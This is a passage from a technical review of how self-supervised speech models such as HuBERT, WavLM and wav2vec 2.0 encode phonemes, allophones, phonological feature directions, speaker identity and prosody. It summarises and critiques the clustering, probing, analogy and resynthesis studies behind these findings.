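| 100 | 45.48 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 46.64 | 1.95 |
| 2,000 | 43.32 | 5.15 |

The phoneme score peaks at 200 clusters, while the speaker score keeps rising. By contrast, clusters of MFCCs score higher for speakers (13.81) than for phonemes (8.96) at 200 clusters.

Despite HuBERT's low speaker scores, the cluster numbers for a whole utterance contain a lot of information about the voice, though a single number contains little. When Sicherman and Adi trained a small network on sequences of cluster numbers, it identified the speaker 65% of the time with 200 clusters.

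### Why one phoneme spreads over several clusters

With 500 clusters and far fewer phonemes, most phonemes will take up several clusters. The splits mostly follow real differences between frames.

Such differences arise partly because a speech sound changes over its duration. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, found that HuBERT's clusters correspond to events smaller than a phone. A stop such as [p] tends to appear as a sequence of different clusters for the closure and the release. Cluster purity is therefore expected to be well below 1 even if the clustering follows the sound perfectly.

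Instances of a phone also differ from one another. Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, measured this spread in TIMIT. Their units are not k-means clusters but the codebook entries that wav2vec 2.0 learns as its training targets. For each phone, they computed the probability $p(u)$ of each of the 640 entries $u$, then the entropy of that distribution:

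$$H = -\sum_u p(u)\log_2 p(u)$$

The average entropy was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0 Base. Vowels were more spread out than consonants (4.28 against 3.78 bits), and /v/ more than /f/ (4.40 against 3.41). These values are far enough above 1 bit to show that phones and units don't match one to one. Abdullah and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the fact that no phone has an entropy of zero. But the model picks an entry from each of two codebooks for every frame, and if both entries count, the minimum is 1 bit, so a value above zero isn't enough to support the conclusion.

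They then compared the distributions of different phones. The closest match for /g/ was /k/, and the closest for the "sh" of "ship" was the "ch" of "chip". Across all pairs, the distance between distributions correlated with the number of phonological features on which the phones differ ($r$ = 0.63). The correlation was higher for vowels (0.77) than for consonants (0.47). These units come from the convolutional layers, where each frame reflects only 25 ms of sound, so the similarities may simply be acoustic and don't show that the Transformer layers group phones by their features.

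Sicherman and Adi tested the effect of neighbouring sounds by replacing each cluster number with a stored snippet of audio and running a recogniser on the result. With 100 HuBERT clusters and one snippet per cluster, the recogniser got 57% of characters wrong. When the choice of snippet also depended on the clusters before and after, the error dropped to 6%, close to the 4% for a neural synthesiser. They suggest that a phoneme gets different clusters in different contexts, but the experiment more directly shows that a cluster stands for different sounds in different contexts.

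Sicherman and Adi also found that some clusters are near-duplicates. They converted speech to cluster numbers, synthesised it, converted it again, and counted how often one cluster had turned into another. Starting from 2,000 clusters, they merged those that were close together and often swapped. They evaluated the result with ABX, which tests whether a sound is closer to another instance of its own category than to an instance of a different one. With 200 HuBERT clusters, the error across speakers was 6.07% after merging, compared with 7.49% for ordinary k-means. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) found that WavLM's finer clusters give each phoneme a more specific set of units, rather than scattering it among unrelated ones.

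### Allophones and neighbouring sounds

Allophones are the variants of a phoneme that occur in different contexts. For example, many English speakers pronounce /t/ as a quick tap of the tongue in "butter" and as a catch in the throat in "kitten". Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* whether the clusters within a phoneme reflect such variants.

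They took the central frame of each phoneme in recordings of healthy English speakers and used k-means to group each phoneme's frames separately into 32 clusters. They then measured how much a frame's cluster reveals about the classes of the sounds before and after it, such as "velar stop" or "high front vowel". For this they used the PNMI formula, with the surrounding sounds in place of the phone. WavLM Large and XLS-R both scored higher than MFCCs and spectrograms. WavLM's score kept rising through the layers, while XLS-R's peaked in the middle layers.

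Choi and colleagues conclude that the models capture allophonic variation, but the recordings had no labels for how the speakers actually pronounced each phoneme. The result could also arise because a layer can encode the next sound through attention, even if the current one is pronounced as usual. A short-window spectrum can't do this. The data also came from only 156 utterances, which had too few examples of some phonemes to try 64 clusters. With so few examples per cluster, the clusters will partly match the contexts by chance. This inflates the scores of all the inputs, so their ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves.

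Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, provide evidence for the attention route. They found that a single frame in the later layers carries phonological information about the previous, current and next phone, and that in WavLM Large's last layer the three occupy directions at right angles to each other. If these parts made up the whole vector, the squared distance between two frames would be the sum of three terms:

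$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta_{\text{previous}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{current}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{next}} \rVert^2$$

For two instances of [t], the middle term is close to zero, so the distance comes from the neighbouring sounds. With enough clusters, k-means will separate a [t] before [i] from a [t] before [m], whether or not the two sound different.

The 2025 study also suggests that small numbers of clusters capture phonemes, large numbers capture speakers, and numbers in between may capture allophones. This is a plausible reading of Sicherman and Adi's table, but there are no exact cutoffs between these ranges. The number of clusters made little difference to scoring atypical pronunciation, which was the purpose of the 2025 study. On recordings of speakers with dysarthria, a speech disorder, the correlation with severity ranged only from 0.613 with 4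 clusters per phoneme to 0.623 with 32.

### Words that sound alike and words that mean the same

Researchers can also compare distances without forming clusters. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, like "dog" and "dig", with pairs that mean nearly the same thing, like "dog" and "puppy", to test which kind of similarity a layer reflects more strongly.

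The synonyms came from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The near-homophones were pairs like "mind" and "mound", where the number of phonemes to change, add or delete to turn one word into the other is at most 40% of the longer word's length. Each word was cut out of a LibriSpeech recording and run through the model alone, and its frames were averaged into one vector. The similarity of a pair was the cosine similarity of its two vectors, minus the average for random pairs. The average was subtracted because the vectors in these layers point in similar directions, so even unrelated words can have a similarity close to 1.

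In every layer of all six models, which included base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, representations of near-homophones were more similar than those of synonyms. Synonyms were somewhat more similar than random pairs. So were English words and their translations in WavLM, which was trained only on English. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models may have limited translation abilities. A simpler explanation is that many translations sound alike, such as "music" and Spanish "música".

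The main result is convincing as a statement about distances, but cosine similarity over all dimensions can miss information held in a few. Suppose that 95% of a vector's squared length encodes sound and 5% encodes meaning. Two synonyms with identical meaning parts and unrelated sound parts would have a similarity of 0.05. Two near-homophones with unrelated meaning parts and a sound-part similarity of 0.7 would have an overall similarity of 0.67. By this measure the layer would look almost purely phonetic, yet a probe that reads only the meaning part would match the synonyms perfectly.

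When Choi and colleagues ran whole utterances through HuBERT Large and cut out the words afterwards, all kinds of word pairs became almost equally similar, even though earlier work had recovered word identity from such vectors. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Pasad and colleagues, who found word meaning in wav2vec 2.0's middle layers using CCA, which doesn't have to weight all directions equally.

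They also weakened one common argument that speech models understand meaning, which is that the models are good at identifying what a speaker wants. On Fluent Speech Commands, a standard test with 31 intents, a decision tree given only word counts got every answer right.

### What clusters can show that a probe can't

K-means doesn't use phone labels, and it mostly follows the directions in which frames vary most. If its clusters match phones, then differences between phones must account for much of the distance between frames. A probe's accuracy can't establish this, because a trained probe can find phones in directions that barely affect those distances. But a poor match between clusters and phones doesn't show that phones contribute little to the distances, because something else, such as the speaker's voice, may just vary more.

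The evaluation does use labels, though. Phone purity labels each cluster with its most common phone, so it makes one choice per cluster. With 10,000 clusters instead of 100, the clustering becomes a kind of probe and, like other probes, needs testing on new speech.

The result also depends on the distance measure. If one dimension of a layer were multiplied by 100, k-means would group frames almost entirely by that dimension, whereas a linear probe could undo the change by shrinking one weight. Unlike the Euclidean distance used in k-means, cosine similarity ignores vector length.

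*What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) used the silhouette score to compare plain distances with distances in a trained projection. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when instances of a phone are closer to each other than to the nearest other phone. The plain version first reduced each layer to the 36 directions with the most variation. The trained version used labels to find 36 directions that separate the phones, then tested them on new speakers. Across these and the study's other tests, a model trained on Dutch usually performed best, but its advantage varied considerably with the measure.

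## Phonological features as directions that can be added

A layer has a direction for voicing if the vector from [p] to [b] points the same way as the vector from [t] to [d]. Adding that direction to the vector of a voiceless sound should roughly give the vector of its voiced partner. The distances between the sounds in each pair don't show whether the directions match, even if the distances are equal.

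Choi, Yeo and colleagues looked for such directions in their paper *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (February 2026). The title echoes a 2013 result for written words, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was close to the vector for "queen".

### From a feature table to a vector sum

In PanPhon's table, [d] differs from [t] only in voicing, just as [b] differs from [p]. Now suppose that a layer builds the vector $r$ of each phone by adding up parts: a part $c$ common to all phones, a part for voicing and a part for place. Subtracting [t] from [d] then cancels everything except voicing:

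$$r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} = (c + v_{\text{voiced}} + v_{\text{tongue}}) - (c + v_{\text{voiceless}} + v_{\text{tongue}}) = v_{\text{voiced}} - v_{\text{voiceless}}$$

Adding this difference to [p] swaps its voiceless part for a voiced one:

$$r_{[p]} + r_{[d]} - r_{[t]} = c + v_{\text{voiced}} + v_{\text{lips}} = r_{[b]}$$

The same sum can also be read as a change in place of articulation, since it adds the difference between [p] and [t] to [d]. It fails if voicing moves the vector in different directions for lip and tongue-tip sounds. The analogy therefore tests whether voicing and place contribute independently, which a voicing probe doesn't.

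Choi and colleagues generated their analogies automatically. They split each PanPhon value into two yes-or-no entries, so that changing from plus to zero is distinct from changing from zero to minus. They kept every set of four phones in which the first differs from the second exactly as the third differs from the fourth. This gave 236 sets from 43 phones in TIMIT, and 468 sets from 57 phones in VoxAngeles, a corpus of recorded words from 95 languages other than English. The sets cover 19 of PanPhon's 21 features, and many of the pairs differ on several features.

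### The cosine test and its two bounds

Two recordings of [b] never produce identical vectors, so the sum can't be expected to match exactly. Choi and colleagues averaged the frames of each phone, as in mean-pooling, and asked whether the cosine similarity between [b] and the sum falls between two bounds:

$$\overline{\cos}(r_{[b]},\, r_{\text{not }[b]}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_{[b]},\, r_{[p]} + r_{[d]} - r_{[t]}) \;<\; \overline{\cos}(r_{[b]},\, r'_{[b]})$$

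The lower bound is the average similarity between [b] and a different phone chosen at random. The upper bound is the average similarity between two instances of [b], where $r'_{[b]}$ comes from another utterance.

This example applies the test to invented three-dimensional vectors. The first coordinate varies mostly with voicing, the second mostly with place of articulation, and the third for other reasons.

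| Instance (invented) | Vector | Cosine with the first [b] |
|---|---|---|
| [b], first instance | (2, 2, 1) | – |
| [b], second instance | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| [p] | (−2, 1, 2) | 0 |
| [d] | (2, −2, 1) | 0.11 |
| [t] | (−2, −1, 2) | −0.44 |
| [p] + [d] − [t] | (2, 0, 1) | 0.75 |

The different phones average −0.11, the second [b] scores 0.89, and the sum scores 0.75. The analogy succeeds because the sum's score falls between the other two. The sum rarely scores as high as a real second [b] because it accumulates the quirks of three separate recordings.

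For each test, Choi and colleagues averaged 1,000 random draws, repeated this ten times, and required that the 99% confidence intervals of the three averages not overlap. The success rate is the share of four-phone sets that pass.

### Success rates in English and 95 other languages

The models are the large versions, with 24 layers, and the figures are for each model's best layer.

| Input | TIMIT | 95 other languages |
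|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| Spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three models learned from English audio, while 68% of the VoxAngeles sets contain at least one phone that TIMIT lacks. WavLM's score is therefore good evidence that its additive structure extends beyond the sounds of English. It's less clear why HuBERT loses half its successes. WavLM Large trained on spontaneous as well as read speech, while HuBERT Large trained on audiobooks, so the recordings may lower HuBERT's score as much as the phones do. Choi and colleagues say their results can't isolate what causes the differences between models.

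The MFCC score depends heavily on when the phone is cut out of the recording. For the main comparison, Choi and colleagues computed the MFCCs over the whole utterance and then cut out the phone. When they cut the audio first, the success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on the other languages, higher than wav2vec 2.0 on both and higher than HuBERT on the other languages. They suspect the rate rose because the volume of each phone was normalised separately. MFCCs therefore have a good deal of additive structure, and only WavLM scores clearly higher on both corpora.

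wav2vec 2.0 may also do badly for a reason that has little to do with phonology. In its later layers, nearly all vectors point in almost the same direction and every cosine approaches 1, which leaves almost no room between the bounds.

### Different peaks for vowels and consonants

HuBERT and WavLM do best at the last layer, while wav2vec 2.0 does best in the middle layers. WavLM's curve also has two smaller peaks, one in the first ten layers and one between layers 10 and 20. To find out where these peaks come from, Choi and colleagues separated the vowel-only sets from the consonant-only sets.

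Vowels produce the early peak in both corpora. Consonants contribute to both smaller peaks in TIMIT, but only to the later one in VoxAngeles. Results for both vowels and consonants are best at the last layer.

Choi and colleagues speculate that consonants peak later than vowels because they need more context. The cues to a vowel lie mostly within the vowel, while the cues to a consonant spread into its neighbours. An aspirated [pʰ], for example, changes the end of the vowel before it and the start of the sound after it. They also found that the models succeed less often when given only the audio of the phone itself. This supports the claim that context helps, but not the claim that consonants peak later because they need more of it.

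### Passing the test without a shared direction

Researchers who work on text have criticised this type of test for years. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, broke the score for word analogies into its parts and found that the largest part was usually the plain similarity between the two words of a pair, such as "France" and "Paris". For the phones here, the dot product behind the cosine splits like this:

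$$r_{[b]} \cdot (r_{[p]} + r_{[d]} - r_{[t]}) = r_{[b]} \cdot r_{[p]} + r_{[b]} \cdot (r_{[d]} - r_{[t]})$$

The first term is large whenever [b] resembles [p], whatever the direction of the difference between [d] and [t].

A phone analogy can pass even when the model has no voicing direction. In a hypothetical case, 30% of every phone's squared length is common to all phones, 50% is common to phones made at the same place, and 20% is unique to the phone. The difference between [p] and [b] is then at right angles to the difference between [t] and [d], so the two pairs share no voicing direction. But the cosine between [b] and the sum [p] + [d] − [t] is still $0.8/\sqrt{1.4} \approx 0.68$, well above the 0.3 between [b] and a phone made elsewhere in the mouth.

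Fournier and colleagues proposed a pairing consistency score to deal with this. It tests whether the differences within correctly matched pairs are more parallel than those within pairs with shuffled partners. If there is a voicing direction, [b] − [p] should be more parallel to [d] − [t] than [b] − [t] is to [d] − [p]. A score of 0.5 means the correct pairs are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means the two groups separate perfectly.

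Choi and colleagues ran this as a second test. The speech models again scored higher than the spectral inputs, so the evidence for shared directions doesn't rest only on resemblance within pairs. But the trend across layers changed. The three models became more alike, and their scores usually peaked in the middle layers instead of the last. Choi and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The second test could use only 36 of the 236 TIMIT sets and 112 of the 468 others, which may account for some of it. Until the rest is explained, the last layer's lead in the cosine test is weak evidence about where phonological structure is strongest.

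A successful analogy can also reflect a pattern that isn't a phonological feature. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, subtracted the vector of "daughter" from that of "daughters" and added the difference to "lip". They tested this in wav2vec 2.0 Base and in a linear projection of its layers trained to tell words apart. "Daughters" ends in [z] and "lips" in [s], but in the projection the result landed near "lips" almost as reliably as when the endings matched. The method even worked with accidental pairs such as "beside" and "besides". In wav2vec 2.0 itself, a mismatch in the final sound usually hurt the result. The original vectors therefore contain the [s]–[z] difference, but the projection mostly removes it and has a direction for the regular ending as a whole.

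### Scaling a direction and resynthesising the speech

Choi and colleagues then asked whether a direction also encodes how strongly a speaker produces a feature. For this they used averages over many phones instead of single pairs:

$$v_{\text{voice}} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{voiceless})$$

They computed such vectors for four consonant features, using only consonants, and for four vowel features, using only vowels. A vector from a single pair of phones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the full average, probably because the two phones often differ in other ways. Averaging 256 random instances on each side brought the similarity close to 1.

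The experiment has four steps:

1. Run a recording through WavLM and take the last layer's vectors.
2. Add $\lambda v$ to every frame of one chosen phone, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between −5 and 5.
3. Turn all the vectors back into sound with a vocoder, a separate network that Choi and colleagues trained to reconstruct audio from WavLM's last layer.
4. Measure the acoustics of the phone in the new recording.

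At $\lambda = 1$, the edit shifts a vector by the difference between the average voiceless and average voiced consonant vectors, and at $\lambda = 5$, by five times that difference.

For vowels, Choi and colleagues measured formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. Raising the tongue lowers the first formant, and so did adding more of the "high" vector. Voiced consonants have more energy at low frequencies, so for voicing they measured the average frequency of the spectrum, weighted by amplitude. This average fell as $\lambda$ rose, then levelled off for consonants that were already voiced. Results were very similar for 3,000 edited utterances from TIMIT and another 3,000 from languages they hadn't used to compute the vectors.

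In spectrograms, adding more of the voicing vector made voicing start earlier in [b], until it extended into the closure, while a negative $\lambda$ delayed it. The vector for stridency, the noisiness of sounds like [s], added energy above 4 kHz to [b] and removed its burst. The rounding vector lowered the formants of [i], although English has no rounded version of that vowel. The paper contradicts itself on nasality. Its summary of expected results has the first formant's bandwidth shrinking in nasal sounds, but its appendix has the bandwidth growing.

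Two controls support the method. With $\lambda = 0$, the vocoder's output had nearly the same measurements as the original recordings. When Choi and colleagues repeated everything with MFCCs and a vocoder trained on them, scaling the vectors had little or no effect, so scaling doesn't work on every input that a vocoder can invert.

### What the resynthesis shows about WavLM

The experiment edits the vectors after WavLM has finished running, so only the vocoder processes the changes. It therefore shows that the direction carries graded acoustic information that a trained vocoder can use, but not that WavLM itself uses the direction. A vocoder will learn to use any direction that helps it reconstruct the waveform, including ones that WavLM computes but never uses. Testing whether WavLM uses the direction would require editing the vectors inside the model while it runs.

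The vocoder also contributes to the smoothness of the changes. Its output varies continuously with its input, so a vector halfway between voiced and voiceless will tend to produce an intermediate sound, even if real speech never yields such a vector. At $\lambda = 5$, the vectors are probably far from anything in the vocoder's training data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one vocoder and that some of the behaviour may be specific to it.

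Natural speech avoids this problem because it requires no editing or resynthesis. In *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis*, Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026) computed similar vectors from healthy speakers in the last layer of HuBERT Base and applied them to 890 speakers of five languages, many with dysarthria. For each speaker, they measured how far apart two classes of sound lie along a vector, relative to the spread within each class. The separation between nasal and oral consonants was 4.2 for one healthy speaker and 1.1 for one with severe dysarthria. Across speakers, the separation fell as severity rose, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.55 for the five consonant features.

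So the directions respond to how clearly people articulate. But the software that marks phone boundaries makes more mistakes on severely dysarthric speech, which also increases the overlap between classes, and Muller and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the two effects. They measure only this overlap, so their results don't show that a half-nasal sound lands halfway along the nasality direction.

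### Previous, current and next phones in one frame

In running speech, a frame also carries information about its neighbours, so simply adding feature vectors can be ambiguous. For example, a frame of [z] after [t] and a frame of [s] after [d] both reflect a stop followed by a fricative, with one sound voiced, the other voiceless, and both made with the tongue tip. If the layer used the same voicing vector for the current and preceding sounds, the two sums would be identical, and it would be impossible to determine from them which sound was voiced.

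The March 2026 study by Choi and colleagues, which found nearly orthogonal directions for neighbouring phones, describes a solution. They took only the central frame of each phone and computed a separate vector for each of eight features at each of five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead. The voicing vector for the previous phone, for example, is the average of all frames that follow a voiced phone minus the average of all frames that follow a voiceless one.

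In WavLM's last layer, the relations among the features were similar at every position, with "high" opposed to "low" and "nasal" close to "voiced". The vectors were shorter for phones farther from the current one. Analogies worked for the current phone, less often for its immediate neighbours, and almost never for phones two positions away.

The right angles between positions are weak evidence of organisation, because WavLM Large has 1,024 dimensions and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The comparison with vectors from the same position adds little. "High" and "low" come from the same vowels with nearly opposite labels, so the labels themselves produce a strong negative cosine between them. The repeated pattern of relations at each position is better evidence, though the labels produce some of that as well.

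The behaviour at phone boundaries is more convincing. Choi and colleagues measured how similar each frame is to the vectors for "current phone" and "next phone" across boundaries where a feature changes. When a voiced sound begins, the frames switch from matching "next phone voiced" to matching "current phone voiced". On average, the two similarity curves cross at the frame where TIMIT's annotators placed the boundary. If each frame summarised a fixed stretch of time around it, we would not expect the switch to follow the boundaries so closely. WavLM's last layer therefore seems to organise contextual information by phone.

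Choi and colleagues suggest that the training task encourages this, because filling in a masked sound requires information about the sounds around it. They masked ten-frame stretches and compared each layer's vectors with those from the unmasked audio. The two sets of vectors grew more similar up to the last layer in HuBERT and WavLM, but similarity peaked in the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0, much like the analogy scores. These results are consistent with the suggestion, although the team didn't retrain any model to test it.

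A network can also keep track of order without using separate directions for each position. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a small recurrent network that takes in an English word phoneme by phoneme and then repeats it. They edited its internal state to replace one phoneme and checked whether the network produced the new word. Edits that shrank and rotated with the phoneme's position worked better than edits that assumed a separate subspace for each position. Unlike the vocoder, the part of the network that produced the words was trained together with the part they edited, so the result does concern what the network uses. This network is very different from WavLM and tracks position from the start of a word. But the March study has no comparable test, so it can't rule out that WavLM's shrinking vectors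 follow a scheme other than separate directions.

### Finding and naming phones with the directions

If the directions are reliable, they should also work as a simple phone recogniser. Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) built one in July, in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*. They compute a vector $v_i$ for each plus and minus value in PanPhon, and turn every frame of WavLM's last layer into a list of activations:

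$$m_{t,i} = 4 \cdot \frac{r_t^\top v_i - a_i}{g_i}$$

The projection $r_t^\top v_i$ measures how far frame $t$ lies along direction $i$. The gap between the averages of phones with and without the feature value is $g_i$, and the midpoint is $a_i$. An average frame scores 2 with the value and −2 without it.

The method names a phone by comparing the activations at the phone's centre with PanPhon's table and picking the best match. It finds boundaries by combining rapid changes in the activations, changes in the spectrogram, and a regression that uses the March finding to predict the previous phone's activations from the current frame. Neither part requires the gradual training that neural networks usually need.

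Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the method with two versions of WavLM that they fully retrained on the same three hours of TIMIT. One learned to label every frame, and the other to output the sequence of phones. The boundary score is the R-value, which is 100 for perfect boundaries. The recognition error is smaller when a wrong phone shares features with the right one.

| Method | Boundaries, TIMIT | Boundaries, seven other datasets | Recognition error, TIMIT | Recognition error, multilingual |
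|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature directions | 80.0 | 72.0 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Retrained, frame labels | 89.6 | 69.2 | 8.7 | 34.2 |
| Retrained, phone sequence | 70.6 | 61.9 | 7.2 | 22.0 |

The directions find boundaries best on unfamiliar data, including accented, dysarthric and non-English speech, but they are much worse at naming phones. Bharadwaj and colleagues emphasise that their recogniser loses less accuracy on new data, but the model retrained on phone sequences still had a lower error on every dataset they tested. Most of the gap comes from misplaced boundaries. The error of the feature directions dropped to 11.1 on TIMIT and 8.4 on VoxAngeles when the correct boundaries were supplied.

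The method needs very little labelled speech. Its scores on both corpora hardly changed when Bharadwaj and colleagues cut the training data to 18 utterances, less than a minute of audio. The structure it finds must therefore already be prominent in WavLM's vectors.

The method can also identify phones that were absent from its training data, because any row of PanPhon's table can be a candidate. With correct boundaries, the error on VoxAngeles was 9.4 for phones absent from TIMIT and 6.4 for the rest. This partly answers the objection that phonological probes may identify a familiar phone and look up its voicing, since a recogniser can't do that for a phone it wasn't trained on. However, it could treat an unfamiliar phone as the nearest English one, and partial credit for the features they share would keep the error low. Reporting the error separately for the features on which each new phone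 differs from its nearest English phone would show how much of the 9.4 depends on this.

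## Where speaker identity and prosody are encoded

The vectors that encode phones also encode who is speaking and the pitch, loudness and tempo of the speech. Speaker identity and pitch in hertz are usually easiest to recover from the lower layers. Tone and stress are easiest to recover from the middle layers or those just above them, close to the best layers for phones. Pitch relative to the speaker's range is almost equally easy to recover from every layer. The results for speaker identity also depend on whether a probe receives one frame or the average of a whole recording.

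### Recognising a speaker from a single frame

*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers produced a single frame, using half of each speaker's utterances for training and half for testing. It ran the probes on every layer of six trained models, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and on a HuBERT with random weights.

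Speaker accuracy varied far more between models than phone accuracy did. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and a related model, data2vec, speaker accuracy fell below that of the untrained network.

The choice of model versions may partly explain this result. The paper lists both models as "base-960h", Facebook's name for versions that it also fine-tuned on transcripts. A model that has learned to output letters needs little information about the speaker's voice. If these were the fine-tuned versions, the result is weaker evidence about self-supervised training than it seems.

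Another odd result is that speaker accuracy rises with depth in the untrained network. Mohamed and colleagues speculate that later layers take in more context, so the network effectively averages its features over the whole utterance. They suggest this explanation only for the untrained network.

An invented example shows why averaging would help. Suppose two voices differ by 2 on some coordinate, which also varies from phone to phone with a standard deviation of 5. In a single frame, the voices are only 0.4 standard deviations apart and overlap heavily. Averaging 100 independent frames shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5, which puts the voices four standard deviations apart. An untrained Transformer would do some of this averaging because, as Chrupała and colleagues pointed out, it mixes all the frames of a recording.

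So a trained layer can score below an untrained one even if its frames together still identify the speaker, since it may encode less information about the voice in each frame.

### Averaging the whole recording

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, averaged each recording's features over time before training classifiers on 20 Mandarin speakers, so the network didn't have to do the averaging itself. Accuracy peaked at 99.3% in layer 1 of wav2vec 2.0, 99.5% in layer 5 of HuBERT and 99.8% in layer 1 of WavLM. It was still about 95% in the last layer of all three.

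Twenty speakers are too few to show the full decline in accuracy across layers. With 98 speakers, WavLM's accuracy was about 97% in layers 0 to 4 but 76% in layers 9 to 12.

*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 models and 1,327 speakers. The probe was an MLP with 500 hidden units, again applied to utterance averages. Pitch, energy and tempo were each labelled high, normal or low. The table gives the best layer for six of the models, with percentage accuracy in brackets. Layer 0 here is the output of the convolutions.

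| Model | Speaker | Pitch | Energy | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 3 (84.3) | 1 (93.2) | 3 (69.5) | 8 (85.3) |
| HuBERT Base | 0 (76.8) | 1 (92.6) | 4 (67.6) | 9 (85.0) |
| WavLM Base | 0 (81.8) | 1 (92.2) | 0 (69.9) | 10 (85.8) |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 19 (96.0) | 1 (94.1) | 19 (73.4) | 15 (86.4) |
| HuBERT Large | 3 (95.2) | 3 (92.7) | 5 (69.3) | 24 (85.7) |
| WavLM Large | 3 (98.7) | 3 (93.6) | 3 (72.7) | 20 (86.8) |

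Probes predict pitch best from layers near the bottom of every model, and tempo from much higher layers. This makes sense because pitch can be measured over a few hundredths of a second, whereas tempo depends on how many sounds occur over a longer stretch. Averaging the frames discards their order, so a tempo probe needs layers that have already summarised some of that order.

The layers that best encode speaker identity vary between models. In HuBERT Base and WavLM Base, no Transformer layer gave higher speaker accuracy than the convolutional layers, while accuracy in wav2vec 2.0 Large peaked at layer 19 of 24. In several of the larger models, accuracy fell partway through the network and recovered in later layers. For wav2vec 2.0 Large, this is consistent with Pasad and colleagues' finding that representations in its upper layers become more similar to the input again, but that finding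 doesn't explain the pattern in other model families. Chiu and colleagues use the result to argue against the view that the last layers keep only linguistic content.

They also report 92 to 96% for emotion, but always answering "neutral" would score about 84%, because about that share of the corpus comes from collections in which every recording is labelled "neutral".

A speaker probe measures more than pitch. Zhou and colleagues separated recordings into F0 and the filtering effect of the vocal tract, then recombined these across speakers. One speaker-verification network retained 79% of its similarity score when the filter stayed the same and F0 changed, but only 26% when F0 stayed the same and the filter changed. A second network, based on WavLM, showed a smaller gap (92% against 82%).

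Pitch still accounts for a lot of the variation between recordings. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged layer 6 of WavLM Large over each utterance and found the direction in which the averages differ most. That direction correlated with average pitch and the speaker's gender. When they shifted every frame along it and converted the result to audio with a vocoder, the average pitch moved between about 100 and 300 Hz, while loudness changed by only 5 dB. As in the voicing experiment of Choi and colleagues, only the vocoder processed the edited vectors, so the result doesn't show that WavLM uses this direction.

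### Speaker information in silent frames

Averaging over an utterance also hides which frames encode the speaker's identity. In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) cut HuBERT's output for each recording into ten equal pieces and learned a weight for each while training a speaker classifier. The last piece, which contained the most silence, got the most weight. When they shuffled the pieces, the large weight moved with that piece, so its position wasn't the reason.

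A further experiment inserted silence at the start of each recording and trained classifiers to identify the speaker from one piece of the recording at a time. The classifiers were correct 49.9% of the time using the inserted silence, compared with 33.7 to 41.6% using the pieces of speech. Without the inserted silence, accuracy on the pieces of speech was 41.8 to 44.0%.

The added silence contains no voice, so attention must have carried the speaker information there from the rest of the recording. Feng and colleagues conclude that HuBERT stores speaker information in silences, and the lower scores for the speech pieces suggest that some of it moved out of the speech. But silence added at the end lowered the scores of most speech pieces only slightly or not at all. The experiment used a weighted sum of all the layers, so it doesn't show in which layers the transfer happens. Some of the information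 that identifies the speaker may also come from the microphone or the room.

### How to measure orthogonality

A frame's vector could encode the phone and the speaker in separate directions or mix them. In a two-dimensional layer, for example, the average vectors for each phone might lie on a horizontal line and those for each speaker on a vertical line, orthogonal to the first. Projecting every vector onto the horizontal line would then erase the differences between speakers and leave the phones as far apart as before.

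If the speaker line instead ran from southwest to northeast, flattening the sheet along it would remove half of the variance between phones. If the speaker line ran west to east, like the phone line, flattening would remove all of that variance. In general, the share of phone variance that remains is $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lines.

In real layers, speaker and phone information each take up many directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found these directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variation in order. They ran it separately on the speaker averages and the phone averages. Their models were CPC and APC, two recurrent networks that predict upcoming frames from past ones. In the larger CPC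 model, the cosine between each of the 20 main speaker directions and its closest phone direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26.

The closest of 38 random directions in that model's 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so the removal experiment is more informative. To flatten a vector $z$ along a speaker direction $v$ of length 1, Liu and colleagues computed

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

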